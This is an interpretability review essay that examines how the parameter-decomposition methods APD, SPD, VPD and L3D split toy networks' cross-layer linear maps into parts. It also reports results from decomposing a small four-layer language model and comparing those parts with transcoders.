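W_out has 50 columns, one for each neuron, and we can split it exactly into those columns. When a neuron's value is zero, we can remove its column without changing the output. If each feature activates only a few neurons, this split needs only a few columns per input.

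With the code lengths used earlier (10 bits to name a part, 8 for each strength), each active column takes 18 bits to describe, while a single component of rank 50 takes 410. Describing the columns separately therefore takes fewer bits if an input activates at most 22 neurons. In that case, W_out would consist of one component per neuron, rather than one mechanism or 100 features.

SPD produces 50 subcomponents in either case, so we have to use the importance values to tell the cases apart. Bushnaq and colleagues write in one place that a single feature seems to activate "many" of the subcomponents, and in another that the subcomponents always activate together. These claims aren't equivalent. If 15 subcomponents are important for one feature and a different 15 for another, the subcomponents shouldn't form one component. Comparing the 50 subcomponents with the 50 neurons, and averaging the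 number that are important on each input, would help settle this.

### What the network computes

Both papers present this network's mechanisms as known, but later work casts doubt on what it computes. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the network's low loss to the fixed random matrix E. Heimersheim is also an author of that paper.

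The feature directions in E are only nearly perpendicular, so the residual stream doesn't deliver exactly x. If M is the difference between the identity matrix and EᵀE, then:

```
residual stream delivers:   x − Mx
MLP has to supply:          ReLU(x) + Mx
```

The diagonal of M is zero, and its other entries are typically about 0.03 in size. Suppose the directions for features 7 and 42 have a dot product of 0.03. When feature 7 is present at strength 1, the residual stream adds 0.03 to output 42, and the MLP should supply −0.03 to cancel it. The MLP's task therefore includes a linear map, M, that mixes the features.

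The advantage came from this extra task. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain MLP directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the MLP no longer did better for sparse inputs than the simple solution that ignores half the features. With random matrices in place of M, the loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose beyond that.

Braun and colleagues had chosen a residual stream of 1,000 numbers because the network beat the simple solution at that width. Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only helped training find a good way of computing 100 ReLU functions. They took an MLP trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to that of the simple solution, so the network hadn't learned a better method that worked without M.

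The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the space spanned by the roughly 50 directions that M stretches by a positive factor, and the entries of W_out W_in were strongly correlated with those of M. But Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain the network. The weights they constructed from M alone beat the simple solution over a range of mixing strengths, but they did worse than the trained weights and were less sparse.

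These results don't directly decide between the APD and SPD decompositions, because neither method was applied to the network. They do weaken the argument that SPD's answer is right because it fits unpublished theoretical predictions about computation in superposition. If the network doesn't compute in superposition, agreement with those predictions is weak evidence. The results also show that "one mechanism per ReLU function" is an incomplete description, because the weights that respond to a feature also have to produce its mixing terms on the other outputs.

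The argument from independent directions still holds, since it depends only on the sizes of the matrices and the position of the ReLU. But nobody has determined, independently of the methods being tested, how many parts W_out should have, so the experiment can't show that SPD recovered the right answer where APD failed.

### A network with a better-understood mechanism

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) changed the network so it would have to compute all 100 functions. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square.

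Raising errors to the fourth power gives large errors more weight than squaring them does. Suppose a network can either compute 50 of 100 functions perfectly and have an error of 1 on each of the rest, or have an error of 0.71 on all 100. The squared errors add up to about 50 in both cases. The fourth powers add up to 50 in the first case and only about 25 in the second, so training with the fourth power should favour spreading the error evenly.

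The trained network spread its error almost evenly over the features, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. Every tested exponent above 2 gave the same kind of result. Adding back the random matrix E, with the features embedded in 1,000 dimensions, made no real difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explained most of how the network works. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix identifies the feature from the set of active neurons. When they moved one feature's neuron values onto another feature's neurons, the largest output was always the second feature's. Replacing the weights with a formula that used only the sets and three numbers raised the loss by just 13%.

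They plan to use this network to test APD and SPD. Its output matrix shouldn't count as a single component by the code lengths above. A feature activates 5.5 neurons on average, so describing the active columns of W_out takes about 99 bits, compared with 410 for one component of rank 50. The best decomposition would then have 50 parts, one per neuron, with five to seven of them active for each feature.

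## Output matrices spread over two and three layers

A mechanism can span the weight matrices of several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of the fact that the sky is blue, which a network may store in neurons scattered over several layers. They still expect a single vector in the space of all the weights to represent this fact. To test whether APD could recover such mechanisms, they kept the task from the previous case, xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs, and divided the 50 neurons between two MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed the same kind of network with SPD and added a version with three MLPs.

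| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 102 |
| Neurons | 25 + 25 | 17 + 17 + 17 |
| Size of each input matrix | 25 by 1,000 | 17 by 1,000 |
| Size of each output matrix | 1,000 by 25 | 1,000 by 17 |

Each MLP reads the residual stream and adds its result to it. With two layers, the steps are:

```
r₀ = Ex
h₁ = ReLU(W_in1 r₀)       r₁ = r₀ + W_out1 h₁
h₂ = ReLU(W_in2 r₁)       r₂ = r₁ + W_out2 h₂
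output = Eᵀr₂
```

Here h₁ and h₂ are the neuron values in the two layers. The network again uses several neurons per function, but these are now in different layers.

### What SPD found

In the input matrices, each subcomponent was important for only one feature. A feature's function uses neurons in both layers, so its component consists of one subcomponent of W_in1 and one of W_in2. Bushnaq and colleagues report 100 such components for the two-layer network and 102 for the three-layer one. This is better evidence than the corresponding result for one layer, where SPD started with only 100 subcomponents per matrix, compared with 400 in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one.

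The output matrices split into 50 subcomponents in total in the two-layer network and 51 in the three-layer one. Both totals equal the number of neurons and are the smallest possible if the matrices have full rank. When an input contained a single feature at strength 0.75, all the output subcomponents were important, whichever feature it was. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore read them as one component of rank 50 or 51 that extends over all the layers. They call it an identity component, although matrices with 1,000 rows and 25 columns can't be identity matrices. Like the identity matrix in the earlier toy model, it applies one fixed linear map to whatever it receives.

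The statement about joint activity is firmer than the one for the single-layer network, where a feature seemed to activate "many" of the 50. It still covers only positive inputs with one feature. If a negative input leaves every neuron at zero, the output pieces are all inactive together, and that would also be consistent with the single component.

Two problems make the result less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the outcome for these networks depends on the random seed, possibly because some starting values are unfavourable, but they don't report how often a run fails. The three-layer network also needed different settings, including an importance coefficient half as large and 128 hidden neurons instead of 16 in each of the small networks that predict importance.

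The other problem is a skew in the two-layer results. For each feature and neuron, the team compared the contribution in the original network with the contribution in the matching subcomponent. The two agreed closely, but the subcomponents' values tended to be slightly too large. The one-layer and three-layer networks didn't show this skew. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know the cause and suggest that the settings may have been suboptimal.

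The comparison uses the output subcomponents only as a sum, so if they add up to the right matrices, the skew must come from an excess in the input subcomponents. If the input subcomponents also add up to the original weights, others among them must subtract that excess on the same feature. They would then respond slightly to a feature that another subcomponent handles, and removing them would make the output slightly too large. Alternatively, the sums may not match the original weights exactly.

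### What APD found

Braun and colleagues gave APD 200 components for the two-layer network and expected about 100 of them to become permanently inactive. The components that stayed active each combined neurons from both layers, and most handled one feature, much as in the one-layer network. Removing half of the components at random had little effect as long as the components for the features present in the input were kept. But the decomposition had more flaws than the one-layer network's, with more components handling two features and the computation for some features again spread over several components.

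Braun and colleagues almost removed both flaws by limiting every component to rank one in each matrix, so that it could no longer contain two complete features. This improves the split of the input matrices, but it also prevented APD from returning SPD's answer for the output matrices as a single component, because a component of rank one in each of two output matrices can't be a shared map of rank 50.

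Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD struggled with more than two layers because it was too sensitive to its settings. Its decomposition is also much larger than SPD's. The two-layer network has 100,000 weights in its four MLP matrices, so 200 full-size APD components contain 20 million numbers, while SPD's 1,600 subcomponents contain about 1.6 million.

### One map from all the neurons

The output subcomponents lie in separate matrices, so we need a reason to call them one mechanism. One reason comes from writing the matrices side by side. Substituting r₁ into the equation for r₂ gives:

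```
r₂ = Ex + W_out1 h₁ + W_out2 h₂
   = Ex + [ W_out1  W_out2 ] | h₁ |
                             | h₂ |
```

The matrix in square brackets has 1,000 rows and 50 columns. It maps all 50 neuron values to the residual stream, just as the single output matrix did in the one-layer network. For three layers, the combined matrix has 51 columns. The argument against one piece per feature carries over too, since 100 patterns of 50 neuron values can't be linearly independent, and neither can 102 patterns of 51 values. (This argument and the calculations in the rest of the section are original working unless a source is named.)

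However, the combined matrix leaves out something that the first layer's output does. W_out1 writes to the residual stream before the second layer reads it, so it also affects h₂:

```
h₂ = ReLU(W_in2 Ex + W_in2 W_out1 h₁)
```

Suppose feature 42 is present at strength 1 and the first layer adds 0.3 in that feature's direction. The second layer then receives 1.3. If its neurons add 0.3 for each unit they receive, they add 0.39, and the two layers together add 0.69. Removing the first layer's output would leave only 0.30 from the second layer, a drop of 0.39. Of that drop, 0.30 comes from the direct path to the output and 0.09 from the path through the second layer.

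If the product W_in2 W_out1 were zero, the indirect path would disappear and the second layer would read only Ex. The two-layer network would then compute the same function as a one-layer network with 50 neurons, and its two output matrices would be one linear map, except that the architecture stores them separately. The larger the effect of this product on h₂, the more the first output matrix also contributes to the second layer's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report the product's size, although researchers could calculate it from the weights.

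The split by feature still fails when the indirect path is included. A ReLU in the second layer might remove some of the interference that passes through W_out1, but the same interference also goes directly to the output, where no ReLU follows.

### Maps that are always active

Bushnaq and colleagues gave a different reason for grouping the subcomponents: they are active together. Suppose a network receives two numbers from a camera and two from a microphone. One matrix copies the camera's numbers to two outputs, and another rotates the microphone's numbers and sends them to two other outputs. The matrices share no inputs or outputs, but the network uses both every time it runs, so this rule would group them, which seems wrong.

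Joint activity puts the two maps in the same component, and so does the description-length formula from the first section. If naming a part takes 10 bits and each strength takes 8, two components of rank two take 2 × (10 + 16) = 52 bits per input, and one component of rank four takes 10 + 32 = 42 bits. Merging saves the 10 bits for one name whatever the two maps do, because the formula includes ranks and frequencies of use but not where a part reads or writes.

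So the shortest description never contains two components that are always active, even if they are maps in distant layers that perform successive steps of a computation. This fits poorly with Braun and colleagues' view of components as steps in an algorithm, since two consecutive steps can both be necessary on every input. APD and SPD already treat biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds, in a similar way. Neither method decomposes them, and the papers count all of a network's biases together as one component that is always active.

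The formula is defensible because its purpose is to record which parts of the network an input used, and naming two parts that are always in use adds nothing to that record. But someone who wants to know what the parts do would still describe the copy and the rotation separately. If the data included inputs with no sound, the rotation would be unnecessary for those inputs, and the formula could favour two components.

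Joint activity is therefore not enough by itself for the output matrices. The better argument also uses the fact that both matrices carry neuron values to the same residual stream, where the same matrix Eᵀ reads their sum.

### Grouping when the answer is unknown

Researchers used known mechanisms to guide the grouping in these toy networks, but they would need a rule for a language model. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed basing this rule on the coding scheme behind the formula from the first section. Braun and colleagues describe that scheme as a mixture of a sparse code, which identifies the active components, and a dense code, which lists every strength inside each active component.

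The clustering procedure that Bushnaq and colleagues added in VPD also uses minimum description length. It forms clusters by what they call stochastic hierarchical merging. Hierarchical merging generally starts with separate items and joins them into larger and larger groups. The researcher also has to choose α.

The calculation below shows how this kind of clustering can work. It uses the cost formula from Braun and colleagues and always makes the merge that saves the most bits, so it is a simple illustration rather than the VPD procedure. We first choose a cutoff for causal importance, so that each piece counts as either active or inactive on each input. For two groups A and B, we then need the following quantities:

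```
b        number of inputs on which both are active
s_A, s_B number of inputs on which only A, or only B, is active
r_A, r_B total rank of each group, added up over all matrices

change in cost from merging = α (s_A r_B + s_B r_A) − b log₂C
```

This extends the earlier calculation for two rank-one pieces to groups of any rank. When only one of A and B is active, the merged component still has to record the strengths of both.

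Suppose there are four rank-one pieces and 100 inputs. P and Q are active on all 100 inputs. R and S are active on five inputs each, and only one of those inputs is shared. Every active piece takes 18 bits, so listing the pieces separately takes 1,800 + 1,800 + 90 + 90 = 3,780 bits. The possible first merges are:

| Merge | Inputs with both | Inputs with only one | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
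| P and Q | 100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| R and S | 1 | 8 | +54 |
| P or Q with R or S | 5 | 95 | +710 |

We merge P and Q, which reduces the total to 2,780 bits. In the next round, adding R or S to the merged pair would increase the total by 710 bits, and merging R with S would still increase it by 54. No merge reduces the total, so the procedure stops with one component of rank two and two of rank one.

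P and Q merge at any α, but the other merges depend on its value. R and S are separate at α = 8 and merge below α = 1.25. At α = 1, merging them saves 2 bits and gives two components of rank two. Below about α = 0.49, all four pieces merge into one component, as they do at α = 0.25. R and S occur together on only one of the nine inputs that use either, so a low α can group pieces that have little to do with each other.

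Always choosing the best next merge can also miss the shortest description. Suppose there are three inputs and three pieces. The first input uses A and C, the second A and B, and the third B and C. At α = 8, the separate pieces take 6 × 18 = 108 bits. Merging any two raises the total to 114, so the simple procedure stops immediately. But merging all three gives one component of rank three that is active on three inputs, and this takes only 3 × (10 + 24) = 102 bits. A procedure that sometimes makes an unfavourable merge at random could get past the intermediate step. (This is a general reason for including randomness in clustering.)

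VPD's developers seldom needed to cluster subcomponents because they could usually interpret each one on its own. Interpreting subcomponents individually is less reliable for maps like the output matrices, whose individual pieces are largely arbitrary.

### How many bits the layer boundary is worth

We can apply the same formula to the two-layer network. On an input that needs all 50 output subcomponents, the alternatives are:

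| Grouping | Bits for the output matrices |
|---|---|
| 50 separate subcomponents | 900 |
| One component per layer, each of rank 25 | 420 |
| One component of rank 50 across both layers | 410 |

Grouping the pieces within each layer gives almost all of the reduction. Joining the two layers removes only one more name. The three-layer network takes 438 bits with one component per layer and 418 with a single component.

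This small saving is easy to lose, because whenever one layer's component is active without the other's, we still have to record 25 unnecessary strengths for the merged component, which takes 200 bits. Merging therefore shortens the description only if the two components are active together more than 20 times as often as one is active alone. If we tested the 100 features one at a time, a single component would still have the shorter description if four of them used neurons in only one of the layers, but not if five did.

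The published plots support grouping the subcomponents into a single component, because every feature activated the subcomponents in all the layers. But measured by description length, the evidence that each output matrix works as a unit is much stronger than the evidence that the matrices together form one unit. If subcomponents in different layers failed to activate together a few times, the grouping across layers would change, while the grouping within each layer would barely change.

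### The bias towards single layers

Braun and colleagues want APD to find the structure of the algorithm that the network has learned, not the structure of its architecture, but they concede that it doesn't fully do this. APD penalises the sum of the individual matrices' ranks, so a mechanism that spans two layers may count as more complex than the same mechanism in one layer.

In these networks, reading one feature into the neurons takes one rank-one piece for each layer that contains some of the neurons. But the total rank of the output map depends on the number of neurons, not on how they are distributed across the layers.

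| Bits when active | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component that reads one feature | 18 | 26 | 34 |
| Whole output map as one component | 410 | 410 | 418 |

The bias therefore affects the components that read features but not the output map. The small increase for the output map comes from the extra neuron. If W_in2 W_out1 is zero, the two networks compute the same function, but the component for a feature takes 18 bits in the one-layer network and 26 in the two-layer network. SPD has the same bias for a different reason. Its importance penalty counts subcomponents, each of which lies in one matrix, so a feature that needs two of them adds about 2 to the penalty instead of 1.

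This bias may have caused errors in APD's results. In the hand-built network that computes four trigonometric functions, Braun and colleagues placed each function's neurons at random in the two layers. In the decomposition they show, two components were each missing their output weights in one layer, and those weights appeared in other components. They suggest that the penalty may have been too large for weights that are alone in a layer, though the general difficulty of training APD on this network could also explain the errors.

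A small calculation makes the first explanation plausible. In this experiment the penalty was the sum of the singular values. All the neurons write to the same output, so the output weights in each layer form a matrix of rank one, whose singular value is its length. Suppose a function has output weights of total length 1 in one layer and a single weight of 0.3 in the other. The single weight adds 0.3 to its component's penalty. If it were in the same layer as the others, the length would rise from 1 to √1.09, which adds only 0.044. A different component that already has output weights of length 1 in the second layer can take over the single weight for the same 0.044. Giving the weight to the wrong function therefore lowers the total penalty, but it causes errors on inputs that use only one of the two functions.

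Bushnaq and colleagues mention a simple alternative for SPD, in which each subcomponent would have rank one in every matrix of the network and a single importance value for all of them. In the two-layer network, one such subcomponent could read a feature into both layers. Another 25 could cover the output map, each with one piece of W_out1 and one of W_out2. An input with one feature would then need 26 subcomponents instead of 52. But the pairing of pieces from the two output matrices would be arbitrary, so these subcomponents would still need to be interpreted as a group.

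Braun and colleagues suggest replacing rank with a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on layers. They speculatively propose a variation of the weight-refined local learning coefficient. This coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights work equally well. It roughly measures how tightly the weights in a chosen part of the network have to be set to keep the loss low. Two versions of a mechanism could then have similar complexity even if one is spread over more matrices.

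Another limitation is that SPD predicts a subcomponent's importance only from that subcomponent's own reading, without direct information about other layers. Suppose the first layer writes a value that the second layer cancels on some inputs. The first layer's subcomponent may be unnecessary on those inputs, but its reading may look the same as on inputs where the value matters. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the importance functions information from the whole network, which might prevent them from marking such subcomponents as active unnecessarily.

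### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Another way to find parts that extend over several layers is to look at how changes to the weights would affect the output. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, developed a method for this, known as L3D. It proceeds as follows:

- For each input, L3D picks a second input at random and measures the difference between the network's two outputs with a loss function.
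- It calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which shows how a small change in each weight would make the outputs more or less alike.
- It approximates the gradient as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set, keeping the largest 10% of the coefficients in each batch.

Each learned direction is a proposed part, which Chrisman and colleagues call a subnetwork. A subnetwork can include weights from every layer, so L3D needs no later clustering step to connect the layers. In one test, a network with four hidden layers computed the squares of five inputs. L3D found five subnetworks, each following one input through the layers to its own output. The reconstruction error was high, at 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute this largely to the 10% limit, which allows an average of half a subnetwork per input when there are only five subnetworks.

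A subnetwork in L3D can also have a rank above one. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network with 30 input features in six groups of five, where the features in a group were always present or absent together. They expected one rank-five subnetwork per group. They gave L3D eight subnetworks, and in the version they show, which used rank three, six became specific to one group each and two remained unused. L3D therefore grouped co-occurring features without a separate clustering step.

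But researchers must set the rank before running the method, and in this test subnetworks of rank one reproduced the gradients nearly as well as those of rank five. A likely reason is that the features in a group were never negative. If the strengths of five features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the single direction with equal entries for all five captures 80% of the average squared length of the vector of strengths. A rank-one approximation can then be good even though the underlying part needs five directions.

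L3D also has no requirement that the parts add up to the network's weights. The directions have length one, and a direction and its opposite are equally good. Its answer to the copying question can therefore be very different from SPD's. For a linear map W with squared error as the loss, the gradient is

```
2 (Wx − y) xᵀ
```

where x is the input and y is the output for the other, randomly chosen input. This is always a matrix of rank one. For the two-by-two identity matrix with x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), it is

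```
|  2  0 |
| −2  0 |
```

With only one direction, along the identity matrix, L3D could reproduce just a quarter of this gradient's squared length. For a matrix that copies d numbers, the identity direction captures at most 1/d of the squared length of any such gradient, or 2% for 50 numbers. If the inputs vary freely, the gradients of the two-by-two matrix span all four dimensions of its weight space, so L3D would need four subnetworks to reproduce them all exactly. SPD finds two subcomponents for the same matrix and treats them as one mechanism.

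With sparse inputs, L3D instead tends to find parts that each represent one feature. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network to output fixed linear combinations of ten features and gave L3D ten rank-one subnetworks. Each subnetwork represented one feature's effect on all the outputs, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. This doesn't contradict SPD's result for the output matrices, because L3D searches for changes to the weights that affect some inputs and not others, while SPD searches for existing parts of the weights that can be removed entirely.

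L3D's use of gradients also limits what it can show about removing a part. A gradient describes only small changes, and Chrisman and colleagues warn that it may be misleading for some mechanisms. In the network that squares its inputs, moving the weights a moderate distance along one subnetwork mainly changed the relevant output, but moving them further began to affect other outputs. SPD avoids this approximation by running the network with parts removed, but the pieces from different layers then have to be joined.

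## Linear maps in a 67-million-parameter language model

In the toy networks, researchers knew in advance which matrices only applied a linear map. In a language model, we have to infer this from the pieces a method returns and when each is active. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD, the successor to SPD, to decompose a small but complete language model into such pieces. A 2025 study led by Christensen had already applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody applying SPD had measured how well a network's output survives the worst combinations of ablations.

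Their model has four layers and reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each layer, every token position has a residual-stream vector of 768 numbers. A layer contains four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two MLP matrices. The 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Most of the rest belong to the embedding and unembedding matrices, which Bushnaq and colleagues didn't decompose. (The calculations in this section are original working unless a source is named.)

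### Searching for the worst ablations

SPD tests its pieces with random masks, and the average error can be low even if some masks ruin the output. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each shift one output by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. Under random masks the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.29. But keeping the 50 upward pieces and removing the 50 downward ones gives an error of 5.

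VPD keeps the random masks and adds others chosen by gradient ascent. The mask for a piece with importance g is still g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1, but gradient ascent adjusts the values of r to make the model's predictions differ as much as possible from the original ones. VPD measures the difference by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Searching from scratch at every training step would be slow, so VPD carries the values of r over from one step to the next and updates them three times per step.

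The damage in the 100-piece example might come from harmless interference, which Bushnaq and colleagues would prefer to tolerate. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same masks for every text in a batch. Masks that exploit interference on one text should do little harm on the others, while a systematic fault in the decomposition would affect many texts.

In one case study, including the search when selecting pieces raised the number kept from six to 150. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a small set of pieces that could make this prediction alone, without using the search. They found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. When the search chose masks for the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces didn't suppress the computations that favour other words.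 The 150 pieces selected with the search kept the probability at 0.443 under the same test.

VPD gives each matrix a leftover term called the remainder. Its importance is fixed at zero, so the search can remove it or leave it in, and a separate penalty keeps it small. The remainder can have any rank, so without the fixed importance, a high-rank map that the model needs could go unnoticed in it.

VPD also replaces the small network that SPD uses to predict each piece's importance with one large transformer, which receives the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text. This transformer has about 540 million parameters, based on its published dimensions, or 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. A network that large could perform some of the model's computation through its selection of pieces, which makes the adversarial masks even more necessary.

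SPD allowed masks to fall slightly below zero, which Bushnaq and colleagues found made training unstable. They report that with a version that avoids negative masks, the spurious splitting that SPD showed under a high importance penalty largely disappears. The earlier split of the toy network's output matrix into one subcomponent per feature was therefore mostly caused by a flaw in the training method. The idealised calculation given for that split had no negative masks, so it can explain only a small part of it.

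### One piece that hides eight mechanisms

A decomposition can also make the opposite error to splitting, by combining separate mechanisms in one piece. Limiting each piece to rank one doesn't prevent this:

```
| 1  1 |  =  | 1  0 |  +  | 0  1 |
| 0  0 |     | 0  0 |     | 0  0 |
```

The matrix on the left has rank one, but it is the sum of two pieces that read different inputs and write to the same output. If the two inputs never occur together, each input needs only one piece.

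Bushnaq and colleagues give a larger example from a theoretical construction called ping pong superposition. The construction fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits in each group of eight share either the neurons they read from or the neurons they write to. Each group's sum therefore also has rank one, and a decomposition could return eight pieces instead of 64.

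SPD's importance penalty gives no reason to prefer the 64 pieces, because each input needs one piece in either case. VPD adds a penalty on how often each piece is important. If all importances are 0 or 1 and piece c is important on s_c inputs in a batch, the two penalties are as follows, each divided by the number of inputs:

```
importance penalty  =  sum over pieces of  s_c
frequency penalty   =  sum over pieces of  s_c × log₂(1 + s_c)
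```

Consider eight inputs that each use a different circuit from the same group. Before dividing by the number of inputs, the penalties are:

| | Eight separate pieces | One merged piece |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of each piece | 1 | 8 |
| Importance penalty | 8 | 8 |
| Frequency penalty | 8 × log₂2 = 8 | 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 |
| Total, with the frequency penalty at half weight | 12 | 20.7 |

VPD used the half weight in the last row for the language model. Description length provides a rationale for the logarithm. An error in a frequently used piece affects many inputs, so we have to store that piece more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. But Bushnaq and colleagues chose the penalty largely by experiment and say they aren't confident it is the best choice.

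They had seen signs of this error in trained decompositions. Some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when the piece's reading was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The new penalty may not have removed the problem entirely. In the final decomposition, one MLP piece is active on female names but also in various other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

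### How many pieces the model uses

VPD started with 38,912 rank-one pieces. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average of 205 pieces had an importance above zero at each token position.

| Layer | Pieces available | Pieces alive | Average important at one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
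| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

If the model used each matrix as a single full-rank map on every token, it would need 24 × 768 = 18,432 pieces per token. The decomposition marks about 1% of that number as important.

In the attention block of layer 1, the query matrix has 15 living pieces, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. Each matrix is 768 by 768. Their ranks may be much higher than these counts, because unused pieces and the remainder can hold weights that the model doesn't need on the data.

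### Giving the method more room

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces. They counted the pieces that were active at least once per million tokens, a cutoff that gives a lower count than the one behind the figure of 9,972. All four runs used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed between them. By contrast, in both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, the number of latents in use rose roughly in proportion to dictionary size when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to about 32,000 latents.

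To check whether the extra latents represented new features, the team also compared directions, using decoder vectors for the transcoders and the writing directions of the second MLP matrix for VPD. They counted two vectors as a match if the cosine between them was above 0.5. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger one. In the half-size VPD run, only 2.7% of pieces had more than one match in the run with four times the original number of pieces. Cross-layer latents also had multiple matches more often than VPD pieces did.

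The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a piece without a match also counts as unsplit. When the team repeated VPD with different random seeds, the best match for a writing direction had an average cosine of only 0.48. Many pieces may therefore have had no match. The flat count doesn't have this problem and is better evidence that VPD doesn't simply use as many pieces as it is allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including a smaller language model trained on simple stories.

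### Different random seeds

To compare results across seeds, the team trained VPD and each transcoder five times. They matched each piece or latent with the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities.

| What they compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD components after clustering | 0.32 |
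| Per-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on activations | 0.61 |

Before training, VPD's directions scored about 0.13 and its rank-one pieces 0.01, so trained pieces are much more alike than random ones but far from identical. The score of 0.28 for whole pieces reflects the same disagreement as the scores for their directions. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their reading directions and between their writing directions, and 0.52 × 0.48 is 0.25.

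Transcoders trained on activations, which is the usual method, agree much better across seeds than VPD does. But these transcoders had only about 4,000 latents, so the comparison doesn't show how well larger ones would agree.

High-rank linear maps could explain some of the disagreement between VPD runs. As with the identity matrix, the individual pieces of such a map can differ between runs while their sum stays the same. But then the clustered components should agree much better than the separate pieces, and they score only 0.32. Either the decomposition contains few such maps, or the clustering didn't group their pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune the clustering carefully. They also suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, so different seeds needn't agree.

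### Sparsity and accuracy compared with transcoders

A good decomposition should reproduce the model with few active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the increase in cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. They counted active parts per matrix or transcoder, per MLP, and by the total number of parameters involved. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the cross-entropy less than either kind of transcoder by all three counts.

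However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce the activations at each layer. When they also trained transcoders on the output, VPD's lead disappeared. With 16 active latents, for example, per-layer transcoders increased the cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The transcoders did well only when the test resembled their training. A transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace just one MLP at a time.

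| Method | Increase when tested as trained | Increase when tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | as low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

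Cross-layer transcoders had the same weakness. A transcoder trained on activations that contain earlier errors learns to correct them, so its latents describe a mix of the MLP and those corrections. VPD's pieces are parts of the original matrices, and its training already masks random subsets of the matrices, so its results change little from test to test.

The matched comparison therefore supports the claim that VPD describes the original computation, but not that it needs fewer parts for the same accuracy.

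The team also compared how coherent the parts are by showing a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts did about as well as those of transcoders trained on activations, provided the test ignored importances below 0.1. VPD's parts did better than those of transcoders trained on the output.

### Attention's value and output matrices

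The attention block contains a true linear map that runs through two matrices. The model has six attention heads per layer. In each head, the query and key matrices determine the attention pattern, which says how much the head takes from each position in the text. The value and output matrices determine what it moves. If A_h(t, s) is the weight that head h at position t gives to position s, then

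```
output at t  =  sum over h and s of   A_h(t, s) × W_O,h W_V,h x_s
```

Here x_s is the residual-stream vector at position s after normalisation. There is no nonlinear step between W_V and W_O, so for a fixed attention pattern the head's output is a linear function of these vectors. If a head gives the previous token a weight of 0.6 and the current token 0.4, it applies one fixed matrix to 0.6x_prev + 0.4x_now. That matrix has rank at most 128, because each head's value vector has only 128 entries.

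A VPD piece can extend over all six heads. Suppose a value piece writes into two heads and an output piece reads what it writes with a strength of 1 in each. If the heads' attention weights on the relevant token are 0.6 and 0.2, the pair passes on 0.8 times the value piece's reading. If the output piece instead reads the second head with a strength of −1, the pair passes on 0.4 times that reading. The attention pattern therefore changes how strongly two fixed pieces connect.

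In the toy models, SPD's pieces for a linear map after superposition were important together and had no separate meanings, unlike the pieces VPD found for the value and output matrices of layer 1. One value piece is active on "and", "or" and "but", and another on words about position in time, such as "December". One output piece is active on the openings of texts, particularly those of scientific papers.

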